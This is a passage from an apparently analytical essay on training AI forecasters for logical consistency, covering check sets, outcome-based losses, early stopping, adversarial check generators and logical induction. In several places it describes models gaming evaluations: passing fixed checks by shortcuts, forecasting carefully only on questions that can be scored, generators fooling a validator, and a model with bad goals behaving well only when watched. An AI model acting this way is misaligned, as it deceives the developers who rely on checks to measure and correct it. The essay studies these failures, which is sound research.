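The comparison with instruction tuning is weak in one respect, because instruction tuning usually gives the model good answers to imitate, which carry information about each task, while a consistency relation requires only that the answers fit together. Pres and colleagues accept much of this. They warn of "degenerate fixed points", such as a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself, and they want developers to combine consistency with a loss based on correct answers or human preferences. They also concede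 that forcing consistency across many contexts might push a model to form a stable picture of itself. If its goals were bad, that could help it notice when it was being watched and behave well only then. They think consistent models would still be easier to audit.

They also argue that it is easier to specify how answers should relate than to specify the answers. That is often true, but their own example of factual consistency gets the relation wrong. It requires the model to call one of two contradictory statements true and the other false. The statements are that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan and that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Both are false, and a model that said so would fail the check. A valid rule for statements that can't both be true would only forbid the model from calling both true.

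No experiment described here settles whether broad training would generalize, because each trained on one relation at a time. Irpan and colleagues showed transfer to new questions with a familiar kind of cue, and *Self-CTRL* showed transfer to new coins and categories under the same relation. Training on a fixed check set could produce this transfer even if the model had only learned to pass the checks in that set. The results of Gautam and colleagues are more relevant to held-out checks, and the untrained behaviour got worse in two of their nine cases. But those cases concern cues that a model should ignore, whereas most forecasting checks, such as Cond, require answers to differ by the right amount. A model can learn to disregard a flattering remark without getting any better at making its answers differ correctly.

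## How far do fixes without an adversary go?

Before building an adversary to write checks, a developer could try simpler fixes. Each has to be judged against two separate problems: a model can pass every check on a list and still be incoherent elsewhere, and a fully coherent model can be wrong about the world.

### More checks, drawn at random

The obvious remedy is to train on a longer list of checks, but this requires many more model calls. Applying all ten checks to one question takes 49 calls, so Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing a few check types at random for each question, particularly in training, though they did not test this. Drawing one type per question reduces the average to about six calls: one to forecast the question itself, two to forecast the related questions, and just under three to write those questions.

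Drawing checks at random would spread the training pressure across all the check types. In the Negation run, ArbitrageForecaster could make forecasts less consistent on Cond because it didn't check Cond. If a developer trained on 1,000 questions with one random check each, every type would come up about 100 times, and the training loss would rise if forecasts became less consistent on any of them.

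But the list is still finite. If each of the ten types is equally likely, the expected loss is

E[V] = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V₁₀) / 10,

which is also the average loss from running all ten checks on every question. Any forecaster with a perfect score on the full list therefore has a perfect score on every draw. That includes the coin-tossing forecaster, which looks only at a question's logical form. An eleventh type could catch it, but a model could then learn to pass eleven types and fail a twelfth. So random drawing makes a longer list affordable, which narrows the first gap, and it does nothing about the second.

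*Revealed Rationality* (2026) tries to avoid using a list of checks by applying a continuous penalty based on a representation theorem, which identifies the rules a set of judgements must obey to fit a single probability distribution. Even if the penalty covered coherence completely, it would be zero for a forecaster that was coherent but wrong.

### Adding outcomes to the loss

Closing the second gap takes information about what actually happened. In their position paper, Pres and colleagues give a general formula for combining such information with consistency. Training chooses the model's weights to maximize

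L + λ · E[ φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ) ]

Here φ is their consistency score of 0 or −1, and λ is its weight. L is an ordinary training objective that scores each answer separately. It can reward correct answers or penalize drift from a reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a forecaster, L could be the negative Brier score on resolved questions, and −V could replace φ.

The choice of L determines how much each of two conflicting answers changes. In the earlier example, the model forecasts 0.7 for x and 0.5 for ¬x. Suppose events like x happen 70% of the time. If L is a Brier score on x, only forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 minimize both L and the consistency term. If L instead penalizes squared distance from the original answers, and the consistency term has a large weight, the model ends up near 0.6 and 0.4. A drift penalty like this can keep a model from collapsing to 0.5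 on everything, but it also preserves the original model's errors.

Yuan and colleagues tested a loss that includes both kinds of anchor. Their system starts with forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which searches the web and answers each question separately. Another model writes related questions of three kinds: the negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain in which each event implies the next. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads the whole group of forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revises each forecast. They trained the smaller model to minimize

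0.33 · Brier score + 0.34 · squared distance from the GPT-5.1 forecasts + 0.33 · inconsistency.

The Brier term covers only the original questions, which came from the benchmark ForecastBench and had resolved before March 2026. The test used 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026. The table shows percentage changes from the GPT-5.1 forecasts for the full method and some alternatives. Negative numbers are improvements.

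| Method | Brier score | Violations, negations and alternatives | Violations, chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | −9.3 | −86.1 | −82.5 |
| Without the inconsistency term | −9.7 | −51.7 | −37.4 |
| Without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7 | −81.7 | −79.4 |
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8 | −100 | −100 |
| GPT-5.1 asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0 | −100 | −100 |

The first two Brier scores don't differ significantly, so the inconsistency term made the forecasts more consistent without measurably changing their accuracy. Most of the accuracy gain disappeared when the smaller model couldn't read the reasoning, but consistency barely dropped. When GPT-5.1 reconciled its own forecasts without training, it removed every violation, but its Brier score got worse.

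One explanation for the earlier bad Negation run was that GPT-4o-mini answered negated questions poorly. GPT-5.1 had the same weakness before training, which is some evidence for this explanation. Its Brier score was 0.176 on negated questions and 0.152 on the originals. After training, the scores were 0.141 and 0.138, even though the Brier term had never included a negated question.

Yuan and colleagues trained on all three kinds of relation that they measured, so none was held out. They also didn't run the training without the Brier term, so their test doesn't show whether consistency training does harm when nothing ties it to outcomes.

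Many researchers now train forecasters on resolved questions without a consistency term. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 100,000 past questions, 90,000 of them synthetic, and reached a Brier score of 0.190 by combining seven training runs. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), the reward is a logarithmic score computed once the outcome is known. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several such rewards on 965 held-out questions, and every trained version had a better Brier score than the base model. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also trained its model to search for evidence. The model scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, practically a tie on 265 questions. A comparison model in *AlphaBet* (2026) is trained with an outcome reward and a penalty for drifting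 from the base model.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on about 52,000 questions written from news articles, with a reward for accuracy and calibration, and then tested them with the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues. Since the reward did not include consistency, every check was held out. The models improved on most checks, but their arbitrage violation on Negation rose by 46%. The size of the overall improvement is unclear, because the main text and an appendix give different figures.

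Together with the second row of the table, this suggests that training on outcomes usually makes forecasts more consistent, though not on every check. The reverse is less dependable, since optimizing consistency alone improved accuracy in only two of the four ArbitrageForecaster runs.

### What outcomes can't reach

Yuan and colleagues trained on questions published from March 2025 onwards that resolved within a year. Paleka and colleagues' 2028 benchmark has no outcomes to train on yet. A developer can train on short-range questions and hope that the skill carries over to distant ones, but can't confirm this until the distant questions resolve.

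The model might also learn to treat the two kinds of question differently. Paleka and colleagues include the resolution date in each question, so a model could forecast carefully on questions that resolve soon enough for the developer to score and use the logical-form trick on later ones. Neither the Brier term nor the ten checks would penalize this, unless a check linked a near question to a distant one. A drift penalty would discourage it if the original model's long-range forecasts were any good.

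When checks do link near and distant questions, the outcome of the near question can sometimes constrain the forecast on the distant one. For example, if astronauts land on the Moon by the end of 2027, the Consequence check requires a forecast of 1 for a landing by the end of 2030. If they don't, the check allows any forecast from 0 to 1.

Outcome training also has weaknesses on questions that have resolved. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns of temporal leakage, and of rewards based on a single outcome, which can teach a model to rationalize whatever happened. A well-judged forecast of 10% scores badly whenever the event occurs, and this averages out only over many questions.

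One way to avoid waiting for outcomes is to train on a judge's grades instead. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trains an agent on 680 questions that had not yet resolved, so that it can't find the answers online. The language model GLM-5.2 grades each segment of the agent's work against a rubric. The judge is given only that segment and the agent's beliefs at the start of it, so its grade contains no information about the outcome. The agent is then again optimizing a stand-in for the outcome, with the same risk that Gao and colleagues measured for reward models.

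### Stopping early

If optimization helps at first and harms later, a developer could stop in between. Karwowski and colleagues worked out when to stop optimizing in simple decision problems, where an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward for each action.

Their account is geometric. They describe an agent's policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. Each policy is then a point, and together the policies fill a region with flat faces and no dents. The total reward is a linear function on this region, so each reward function has one direction in which the total rises fastest. Let θ be the angle between the directions for the proxy (the reward used in training) and the true reward.

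Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If θ is less than 90 degrees, the true reward also rises at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the region and can then raise the proxy only by moving along that face. This new direction may lower the true reward. Each further face forces another turn, so more optimization brings more risk.

The stopping rule follows from these angles. Suppose the policy is moving at an angle a to the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction is within θ of the proxy's, so in the worst case it is a + θ away from the direction of movement. The true reward is certain to rise only while a + θ is less than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos a > sin θ. The developer can measure cos a, because it is the rate at which the proxy is rising, divided by the fastest possible rate. Training should therefore stop when

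proxy reward gained / distance moved < sin θ · fastest possible rate.

If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the rate of gain falls below half its maximum. At 60 degrees, it stops when the rate falls below 87% of its maximum, which may be very early. If the rate of gain declines steadily during training, this rule picks the stopping point on the path with the best worst-case outcome.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grid worlds, trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of problem. It loses this reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

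The developer also has to know an upper limit for θ. An estimate that is too high only makes training stop sooner than necessary, but if it is too low, the result can be as bad as having no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by evaluating the true reward directly, for instance through expert judgement. For a forecaster, direct evaluation requires outcomes, which are unavailable for the questions where consistency checks are most needed.

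Nobody seems to have tried the rule on consistency checks. The theory doesn't transfer directly, because it assumes a reward for each action, whereas a violation score compares answers to separate questions. Stopping early wouldn't have fixed the ArbitrageForecaster runs either. Two of them had lost accuracy by the end of the first round, and in the other two the best round beat the last by at most 0.002 on the Brier score. Early stopping doesn't close either gap, and at best it limits how far training pushes a model to exploit them.

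Yuan and colleagues used a more practical version. Every 20 training steps, they computed the loss on a separate set of resolved questions and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss. This requires no estimate of θ, but it does require outcomes.

### Held-out checks as an alarm

A developer without outcome data could monitor consistency on checks left out of training, and stop training when it gets worse. The ArbitrageForecaster runs give this idea some support. The average violation over all ten checks rose along with the Brier score in the Negation run, and both fell in the Paraphrase run. Two runs on one model are only suggestive evidence, though, and in the combined run the average barely changed while accuracy got worse.

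The held-out checks alone give a better signal. The table shows their average, calculated from the published results, after each round of the two runs that lost accuracy.

| Round | Negation run, held-out checks | Negation run, Brier score | Combined run, held-out checks | Combined run, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.185 | 0.031 | 0.185 |
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.204 | 0.037 | 0.188 |
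| 2 | 0.044 | 0.202 | 0.035 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 0.201 | 0.037 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.051 | 0.201 | 0.039 | 0.202 |

In both runs, the alarm would have correctly gone off after the first round, but it was less reliable after that. Results on the held-out checks kept getting worse in the Negation run while accuracy barely changed, and they improved slightly in the second round of the combined run while accuracy fell.

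The choice of held-out checks also matters. In the first round of the Negation run, the average violation on Paraphrase, Consequence, Or and ExpEvidence fell from 0.010 to 0.007, while the Brier score worsened more than in any other round. A developer who had held out only those four checks would have seen no warning. A constant forecast of 0.5 passes all four, so they are poor at detecting forecasts that are losing information. No choice of held-out checks can detect a model that is coherent but wrong, so the alarm helps only with the first gap.

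A held-out set of checks also becomes less reliable the more it is used. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best held-out score. Even if all 20 are equally good and their scores differ only by random noise, the best score will on average be almost 1.9 standard deviations better than the mean. If some versions have learned shortcuts that work on the held-out checks, the developer will tend to pick one of those. Repeating this selection over many rounds optimizes the model against the held-out checks, though more slowly than training on them would.

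A developer can guard against this by reserving further checks for a single final test and never using them to make a choice. But splitting ten types of check between training, deciding when to stop and the final test leaves few for each. If the model fails the final test and the developer changes the model in response, the next final test needs new checks.

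## How would an adversary that writes the checks work, and where could it fail?

Held-out checks become less useful as they are reused, and a developer has only a limited supply of them. An adversarial check generator would keep producing new ones. It would propose sets of related questions that it predicts the model will answer inconsistently, and its proposals would change as the model changes. Paleka and colleagues describe the idea in a single sentence, which leaves most of the design open.

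### The proposal as a game

The game has two players, the check generator G and the forecaster F, and a validator that acts as referee. A proposed check c contains a few questions and a list Ω of the combinations of outcomes that G claims are possible. Let a(c) be 1 if the validator accepts the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The players compete over one quantity,

J = E over c from G of [ a(c) · V(F, c) ] + μ · B(F),

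where V is the violation score, B is the Brier score on questions that have already resolved, and μ is the weight of that second term. G tries to raise J and F tries to lower it. Since G has no influence on B, it simply looks for the largest violations that the validator will accept. B is there for the forecaster's sake. Without it, F could win by adopting any probability distribution whatever, including one that was certain of a Harris victory in 2024.

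The arbitrage metric suits this game well. Paleka and colleagues define it for any relation between questions, not just their ten templates, so a generator that invents a new type of check only has to supply the list Ω. The bettor's guaranteed profit is then the smallest of several concave functions of the prices, and standard optimization software can find its maximum if the list is short, but the difficult part is getting the list right.

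To see a round of the game, take the coin-tossing forecaster, which gives 0.5 to every simple question and passes all ten fixed checks.

1. The generator writes three questions, one for each of three candidates in an election, and claims that at most one of them can win. That leaves four possible outcomes, including a win for somebody else.
2. The validator reads the resolution criteria and confirms that all three questions concern the same election and that it has a single winner.
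3. The forecaster answers each question separately and gives 0.5 each time.
4. The bettor lowers each price to 1/3. She earns log(32/27), or about 0.170, if one of the three wins, and more if none does. The violation score is therefore 0.170.
5. Training makes the generator more likely to propose checks like this one. It also moves the three forecasts towards 1/3, while the Brier term pulls the forecasts on resolved questions towards what actually happened.

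If the forecaster now gives 1/3 to each candidate, the generator gets no reward for the same check and needs a different one. Suppose the first two candidates are the only women running. The generator can produce the question "Will a woman win?", which looks simple but means "Will the first or the second candidate win?" A forecaster that relies on logical form still gives 0.5. Together with the two forecasts of 1/3, this produces a violation score of about 0.020, twice the threshold for failure.

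Unlike in the first round, the validator can't rely on logic alone in the second, because it needs to know which candidates are running. The forecaster has also learned nothing about who will win.

### Does a moving target escape Goodhart's law?

The main argument for such a game is that Goodhart's law applies to static objectives. A model trained against a fixed list of checks can find a shortcut and keep it. If the objective is instead the outcome of a game against an opponent that adapts, the opponent can attack every shortcut the model finds. The opponent only needs to keep finding cases where the shortcut fails, even if the training objective doesn't steadily improve, until a general solution becomes easier to learn than a growing set of exceptions.

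For example, the simple Negation rule only recognizes questions of the form "Will X not happen?". A generator could instead ask whether X will fail to happen, whether the incumbent will lose, or whether the record will survive the season. A rule that still worked after enough of these questions would have to recognize negation in almost any wording.

An obvious objection is that using an adversary only moves the proxy. The developer no longer optimizes against a fixed set of rules, but someone or something still has to decide which of the adversary's examples count. In this game the validator decides, and the generator earns its reward for violations of accepted checks, which are a proxy for violations of valid ones.

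The reply is right, I think most readers will agree, as far as it goes.

Moving the proxy can still be worthwhile, because judging whether one question is the negation of another is usually much easier than forecasting the answer to either. The developer's gain depends on how reliable that judgement remains against a trained adversary.

John_Maxwell (2019), in the LessWrong post *The Goodhart Game*, doubts that adversaries have much to do with Goodhart's law and considers the link a loose analogy. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has designed to make a model err, whereas in Goodhart's law the system itself chooses something to maximize a score and may happen to choose badly.

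John_Maxwell proposes a contest that measures the problem more directly. A program receives labelled data from some function and guesses where the function is highest. Its score is its regret, the function's true maximum minus the value at the guess. The organizers can make the contest harder by adding noise to the labels, or by restricting the guess to a region with little or no labelled data. They can also make most values negative and let the program abstain for a score of zero. In this contest, the usual adversarial example is an odd special case in which an opponent inspects the program and leaves it only two options. He thinks such cases are rare in the real world.

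Regret is a useful idea for forecasters too. A developer who picked the Negation wrapper for its low Negation score would have got a Brier score of 0.201, while another of the four runs reached 0.173. The difference of 0.028 is the regret, or how much the developer lost by trusting the wrong score. A check generator only finds inconsistencies, and finding many of them doesn't guarantee lower regret.

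Charlie Steiner, commenting on John_Maxwell's post, objected that training a system to do well in such a contest requires a nested loop. Each training example for the outer system is a model that somebody has to train on its own examples, so the work will always lag behind the most advanced models. He still expected the work to yield useful general lessons, especially where extra computing power doesn't bring qualitatively new abilities.

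The same nesting would affect a check generator that is rewarded for how much more accurate the forecaster becomes after training on its checks. A developer would prefer this reward to the current violation score, but measuring it takes a training run for every batch of checks, while the violation score takes only one round of forecasts.

### The theoretical ideal

In one setting, a forecaster provably wins against every adversary of a certain kind. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) studied how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

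Ordinary probability theory can't do this. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact then follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has worked the digit out. No reasoner with limited computing power can meet that standard. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore weaken the ban on Dutch books to cover only those that an efficient program could find.

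Their setting is a market in which a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. It has these parts:

- On each day n, the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement. The prices are the reasoner's probabilities.
- A deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems.
- A trader is a program that issues buy and sell orders each day. The size of an order may depend on the prices, but only continuously, so that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in the order.
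- A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n is at most some polynomial in n.

On any day, the published theorems rule out some combinations of truth values and leave others open. A trader exploits the market if, across all days and all combinations still open on each day, its net worth never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. It can lose only a limited sum before the theorem is published, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day.

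The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploits the market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the intuition for why this requirement is so strong. If the prices never came to reflect some pattern in logic that an efficient method could identify, a trader could use that method to make money forever, so the prices must come to reflect every such pattern.

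### How one market answers every trader

Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to compute prices that meet the criterion. Their algorithm combines all efficient traders into one and sets prices against the combined trader.

1. List every program together with every polynomial time limit. If a program exceeds its limit on some day, it makes no trade that day. This list contains every efficient trader.
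2. Give each trader a budget of b dollars, and scale down its orders so that it can't lose more than b in any combination of truth values that is still open. Do this for every whole number b.
3. Let the k-th trader join on day k, and add up all the budgeted traders with weights of 2^(−k−b). The sum is a single supertrader. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the supertrader could too.
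4. Choose prices at which the supertrader has no profitable trade.

The last step relies on a rule that raises the price of whatever the supertrader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1 dollar. Because the supertrader's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the supertrader buys only at one dollar and sells only at zero, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm finds prices close enough to these that the supertrader earns at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Its total profit is then at most one dollar, so it doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

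Continuity ensures that a stable price exists. Consider a statement that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other would leave the market with no stable price. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling has to pass through a price at which it does neither.

In terms of the game, the market is the forecaster and the traders are the check generator. A trader doesn't need to know what is true. If it sees "φ" and "not not φ" at different prices, it can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one without knowing what φ means. This suggests that a fairly simple check generator can expose errors in a much more knowledgeable model.

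But here the deductive process acts as the validator, and no trader can influence it. A trader that wrongly treats two statements as opposites gains nothing from the mistake, because the combinations of truth values it overlooked still count against its net worth until a theorem rules them out. A language model acting as the validator doesn't provide this protection.

### What the ideal guarantees, and when

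The guarantees are strong, but they hold only in the limit. The prices converge to a coherent probability distribution. For any efficiently generated sequence of theorems, the price of the n-th theorem on day n approaches one dollar, however hard the theorems are to prove. If the digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, the price of "the n-th digit is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents.

None of this guarantees that the prices are reasonable on any particular day. A trader exploits the prices only if its profit grows without limit, so they could be absurd for the first million days without violating the criterion. The trader that would detect a given error might not join the market until day one billion.

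The algorithm also needs a prohibitive amount of computation. It searches for suitable prices by trying one set after another, and tests each set against every assignment of truth values to the statements the supertrader trades. With s statements, there can be 2^s assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not intended for practical use. A developer could make the algorithm faster by admitting only faster traders, but the market would then be safe only from those traders. Similarly, when a check generator finds no more violations, the developer has learned only that this generator found none with the computation it was given.

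Logical induction also deals mainly with uncertainty that more thinking can remove. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast this with uncertainty about an unseen coin toss, which thinking can't reduce. Most questions about 2028 involve both kinds. A better adversary could help only with the first kind, because the second requires evidence about the world.

### Deciding whether forecasts are coherent

No practical program can decide whether any given list of forecasts is coherent unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. A developer therefore probably can't avoid the game by writing such a program.

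That problem is satisfiability. The task is to decide whether a statement built from simple yes/no questions using "and", "or" and "not" is true for any combination of answers. Suppose a forecaster gives such a statement a probability of 1. This single forecast is coherent exactly when some combination makes the statement true, so a program that could decide coherence could also solve satisfiability. Nobody knows a method for satisfiability that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. Trying every combination works for 10 questions, which have 1,024 combinations, but 40 questions have about 1.1 trillion.

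Coherence can also be easier for someone else to confirm than incoherence. If n forecasts are coherent, they fit some distribution over at most n + 1 outcomes, which anyone can verify with a little arithmetic. The evidence for incoherence is a Dutch book, and confirming that it makes money in every possible outcome may mean going through all of them. The check generator's output is always a claim of incoherence, which is hard to confirm in large cases.

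Small checks avoid the problem. The ten fixed checks involve at most three simple questions each, so there are at most eight combinations of answers. Many larger checks, such as one about an election with eleven candidates and one winner, also have a convenient structure. But a validator that can only handle small or conveniently structured checks will leave some conflicts undetected, and training on the accepted checks does not reward a model for fixing them.

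### The main failure: a false check

All of this assumes that the validator is right. Suppose that in a football match, the true probabilities are 45% that Team A wins, 30% that Team B wins and 25% that they draw. A perfect forecaster gives 0.45 to "Will Team A win?" and 0.30 to "Will Team B win?" The generator presents the second question as the negation of the first, and the validator fails to account for a draw.

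The two forecasts add up to 0.75, so the forecaster fails the Negation check with a score of about 0.066, more than six times the threshold. The corrected prices are about 0.58 for Team A and 0.42 for Team B. The table shows how large the supposedly guaranteed profit is.

| Result | True probability | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Team A wins | 0.45 | 0.066 |
| Team B wins | 0.30 | 0.066 |
| Draw | 0.25 | −0.458 |

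The bettor loses about 6.5 cents on average because she is betting against the true probabilities. The violation score leaves out the draw because the generator's list Ω leaves it out. With a correct list, which includes the draw, the same two forecasts score zero.

Training on this check would make a perfect forecaster worse. Moving from 0.45 to 0.58 raises the expected Brier score on the Team A question by about 0.017, roughly as much as accuracy fell over the whole Negation run. If the training data include many resolved football matches, the Brier term will counteract this change. It can't do so directly for questions about 2028, and the same mistake is easy to make with less familiar events. For example, a committee may withhold a prize, or a lawsuit may settle with no ruling for either side.

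An occasional false check would do little harm in a fixed set. In the game, the generator receives the same 0.066 for this one as for a real inconsistency of that size, so training teaches it to write more false checks. False checks also become a larger share of the total as the forecaster improves. Suppose the generator proposes 9,000 valid checks and 1,000 false ones, the validator accepts every valid check and 5% of the false ones, and every false check produces a violation.

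| Stage | Violations from valid checks | Violations from false checks | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster fails 20% of valid checks | 1,800 | 50 | 3% |
| Forecaster fails 0.5% of valid checks | 45 | 50 | 53% |
| The same forecaster, but half of all proposals are false | 25 | 250 | 91% |

The validator is equally accurate in all three rows. The numbers are invented, but the trend doesn't depend on them. A validator accurate enough to clean a fixed dataset may be far too inaccurate for the late stages of adversarial training.

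### How easily could a generator fool the validator?

Paleka and colleagues used a language model as their validator, and the task was hard even without an adversary. A separate filter for unclear or badly specified questions passed only 242 of the more than 500 they had taken from prediction sites. They also remark that only the newest language models could write detailed resolution criteria that match a compound event.

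In one of their published examples, the question's title and resolution criteria differ in a way a generator could use. The title specifies that SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but the criteria allow a landing on or before December 31, 2030. A landing in the summer of 2030 would satisfy the criteria but not the title. If a generator wrote a "paraphrase" whose criteria followed the title, a careful forecaster would rightly give the two versions different probabilities.

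More search makes such gaps easier to find. *Goodhart's Law Example*, another LessWrong post, cites an early experiment with mathematical word problems, in which one model wrote many solutions and a second model, the verifier, picked the best. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, results improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then got worse. The researchers attributed the decline to wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, which a larger search was more likely to find. This happened even though the first model wasn't being trained to fool the verifier, the way a check generator would be.

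FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, treats this as a general weakness. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) starts from the claim that all machine learning systems of the time were vulnerable to adversarial attack, and examines what follows when one system helps train another. It rates the risk that the main system will exploit its helper as high for learned reward models and for oversight methods such as debate, and as low to medium for adversarial testing, though it calls these ratings subjective. A check generator is a form of adversarial testing, but its reward depends directly on the validator's approval, which gives it a strong incentive to exploit the validator, as in the high-risk cases.

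A developer can respond by penalizing the generator for every rejected check. With a penalty of 0.01, the false football check earns a positive reward on average only if the validator accepts it more than about 13% of the time. The penalty would deter careless mistakes, but it would also push the generator towards the false checks that the validator accepts most often and discourage valid checks that are unusual enough to risk rejection.

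A better defence might be to ask the validator for a counterexample instead of a verdict. "Describe a way in which neither team wins" is an easy request, and one valid answer is enough to reject the check. The developer could also train a third model to find counterexamples, rewarding it for each valid one. Somebody would have to judge them, but it is easier to judge whether a football match can end in a draw than whether a list of outcomes is complete.

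Paleka and colleagues also left open the possibility of a grader that judges whether a group of forecasts makes sense together without using formulas. It could catch absurdities that no formula covers. But it would be a worse target for an adversary than the validator, because the size of the violation would then also depend on a language model's opinion.

### Valid checks that teach little

A generator that doesn't cheat can still be useless, for example by writing contrived questions. The arbitrage metric is very sensitive near 0 and 1, so it rewards questions about very unlikely events. Forecasts of 0.001 for an event and 0.98 for its negation add up to 0.981 instead of 1, and they score about 0.012, which counts as a failure. A generator could therefore do well by chaining unlikely events into questions nobody would ask. The difference between 0.1% and 2% sometimes matters, but a forecaster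 trained mostly on such questions might get worse at ordinary ones.

Paleka and colleagues limited this problem in their fixed set by scoring possible combinations for relevance and keeping the top 200 of 2,000 for each check. In the game, the generator would also have to satisfy the relevance score, which would have the same weakness as the validator.

The generator may also repeat itself. Once it has found a question form that reliably produces large violations, its reward doesn't encourage it to search for another until the forecaster has fixed the first. Paleka and colleagues removed near-duplicate titles from their synthetic questions by comparing text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. That would catch two similar questions about the same election, but not the same question form applied to an election, a chess tournament and a film award. A developer could reward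 the generator for violations of many logical forms, but would then need a list of forms to count, and the generator was meant to go beyond such a list.

### Cycling and imbalance

Training might also go in circles. Suppose a forecaster has a single adjustable setting t, and its violation scores are t on one kind of check and 1 − t on another. At t = 0.3 the second kind has the higher score, so the generator writes checks of that kind, and a training step of 0.4 moves t to 0.7. Now the first kind has the higher score, and the next step moves t back to 0.3. Each step reduces the violation the generator just found, but the larger of the two scores is still 0.7 in every round.

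A real model has billions of settings, and a coherent one would score zero on both kinds of check. But the Negation run showed that training a model to pass one check can make it do worse on another. Smaller steps and mixing old checks in with the new would help. The supertrader in logical induction does something similar by keeping every trader in the mixture rather than switching to whichever is doing best.

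Training can also become unstable when one side gets too far ahead, as is known to happen in generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a detector of fake images. If the forecaster passes every check, the check generator earns zero for every proposal and has nothing to learn from. If the check generator always wins with bizarre questions, the forecaster may learn only to handle bizarre questions. Nothing in the game J corrects these imbalances, so a developer would have to add a mechanism that does, perhaps by giving more training to whichever side is behind.

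### An adversary weaker than the model

John_Maxwell imagines a model that is right 99% of the time and an opponent that is right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. The opponent searches for inputs on which the two disagree. In about ten of every eleven disagreements, the opponent is right and the model is wrong. The example is more worrying if the accuracies are reversed, because the opponent would then be wrong in about ten of every eleven disagreements.

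The adversary can do harm when the forecaster is more accurate than it is. If the forecaster reads the relation between questions correctly 99.9% of the time, and the generator and validator together do so only 99% of the time, then about ten in eleven disagreements are the adversary's mistakes. Training on them would make the forecaster worse. Consistency checks are meant to help with models whose answers people can't grade, so the forecaster may well be the strongest system available.

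Logical induction suggests that the adversary could still work despite this. A trader can be much simpler than the market if it sticks to relations it can get right, such as the one between a statement and its double negation. A weak generator with a strict validator could do the same, but it would find only shallow inconsistencies, and FutureSearch reports that the best forecasting agents already make few of those.

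### The rising cost of each violation

Finding each violation takes more model calls as the forecaster improves. A check with three questions takes at least five calls: one to write it, one to validate it and three to forecast. If one proposal in 50 reveals a valid violation, finding each violation takes at least 250 calls. If the rate drops to one in 1,000 as the forecaster improves, each takes at least 5,000, and a training set of 1,000 violations takes at least five million. Better validators require more computation, particularly if they search the web for possible outcomes that the generator left out.

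A developer could save money by reusing old violations, but those would form another fixed set of checks. A fair evaluation would therefore compare the adversary with other uses of the same budget, such as more resolved questions or a larger random sample of ordinary checks.

### What a successful demonstration would have to show

A falling violation score during the game would prove very little, since the forecaster might have learned to beat one particular generator, or the generator might have got worse. A convincing experiment would train four copies of one model with the same amount of computing power: one on outcomes alone, one on outcomes and a fixed check set, one on outcomes and checks from a generator that never adapts, and one on outcomes and the full game. The third copy is needed to tell whether the benefit came from the adversary or just from a greater variety of checks.

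The forecaster trained in the full game would then have to commit fewer violations on types of check that neither the generator nor the validator helped write. The people who write those checks should keep their methods secret until the end. John_Maxwell recommends the same for his contest, because entrants who know how the organizers produce their functions can tailor programs to them. The trained forecaster should also face a new generator, trained from scratch against it with at least as large a budget as the first. If the new generator quickly finds many valid violations, the players in the original game were probably cycling through strategies without making lasting progress.

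People would have to inspect a random sample of accepted violations from every stage of training, not just from the beginning, when false checks are rare. They should report what share were false and whether the forecaster's answers were reasonable in those cases.

The test must also measure accuracy. On questions that resolve after training ends, the forecaster from the full game should have a Brier score at least as good as that of the copy trained on outcomes alone. If it is more coherent and equally accurate, the adversary has solved the problem of overfitting to a fixed list of checks. The Brier score would have to improve to show that the adversary also helps a model predict the future.

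## How far has automatic search for inconsistent forecasts got?

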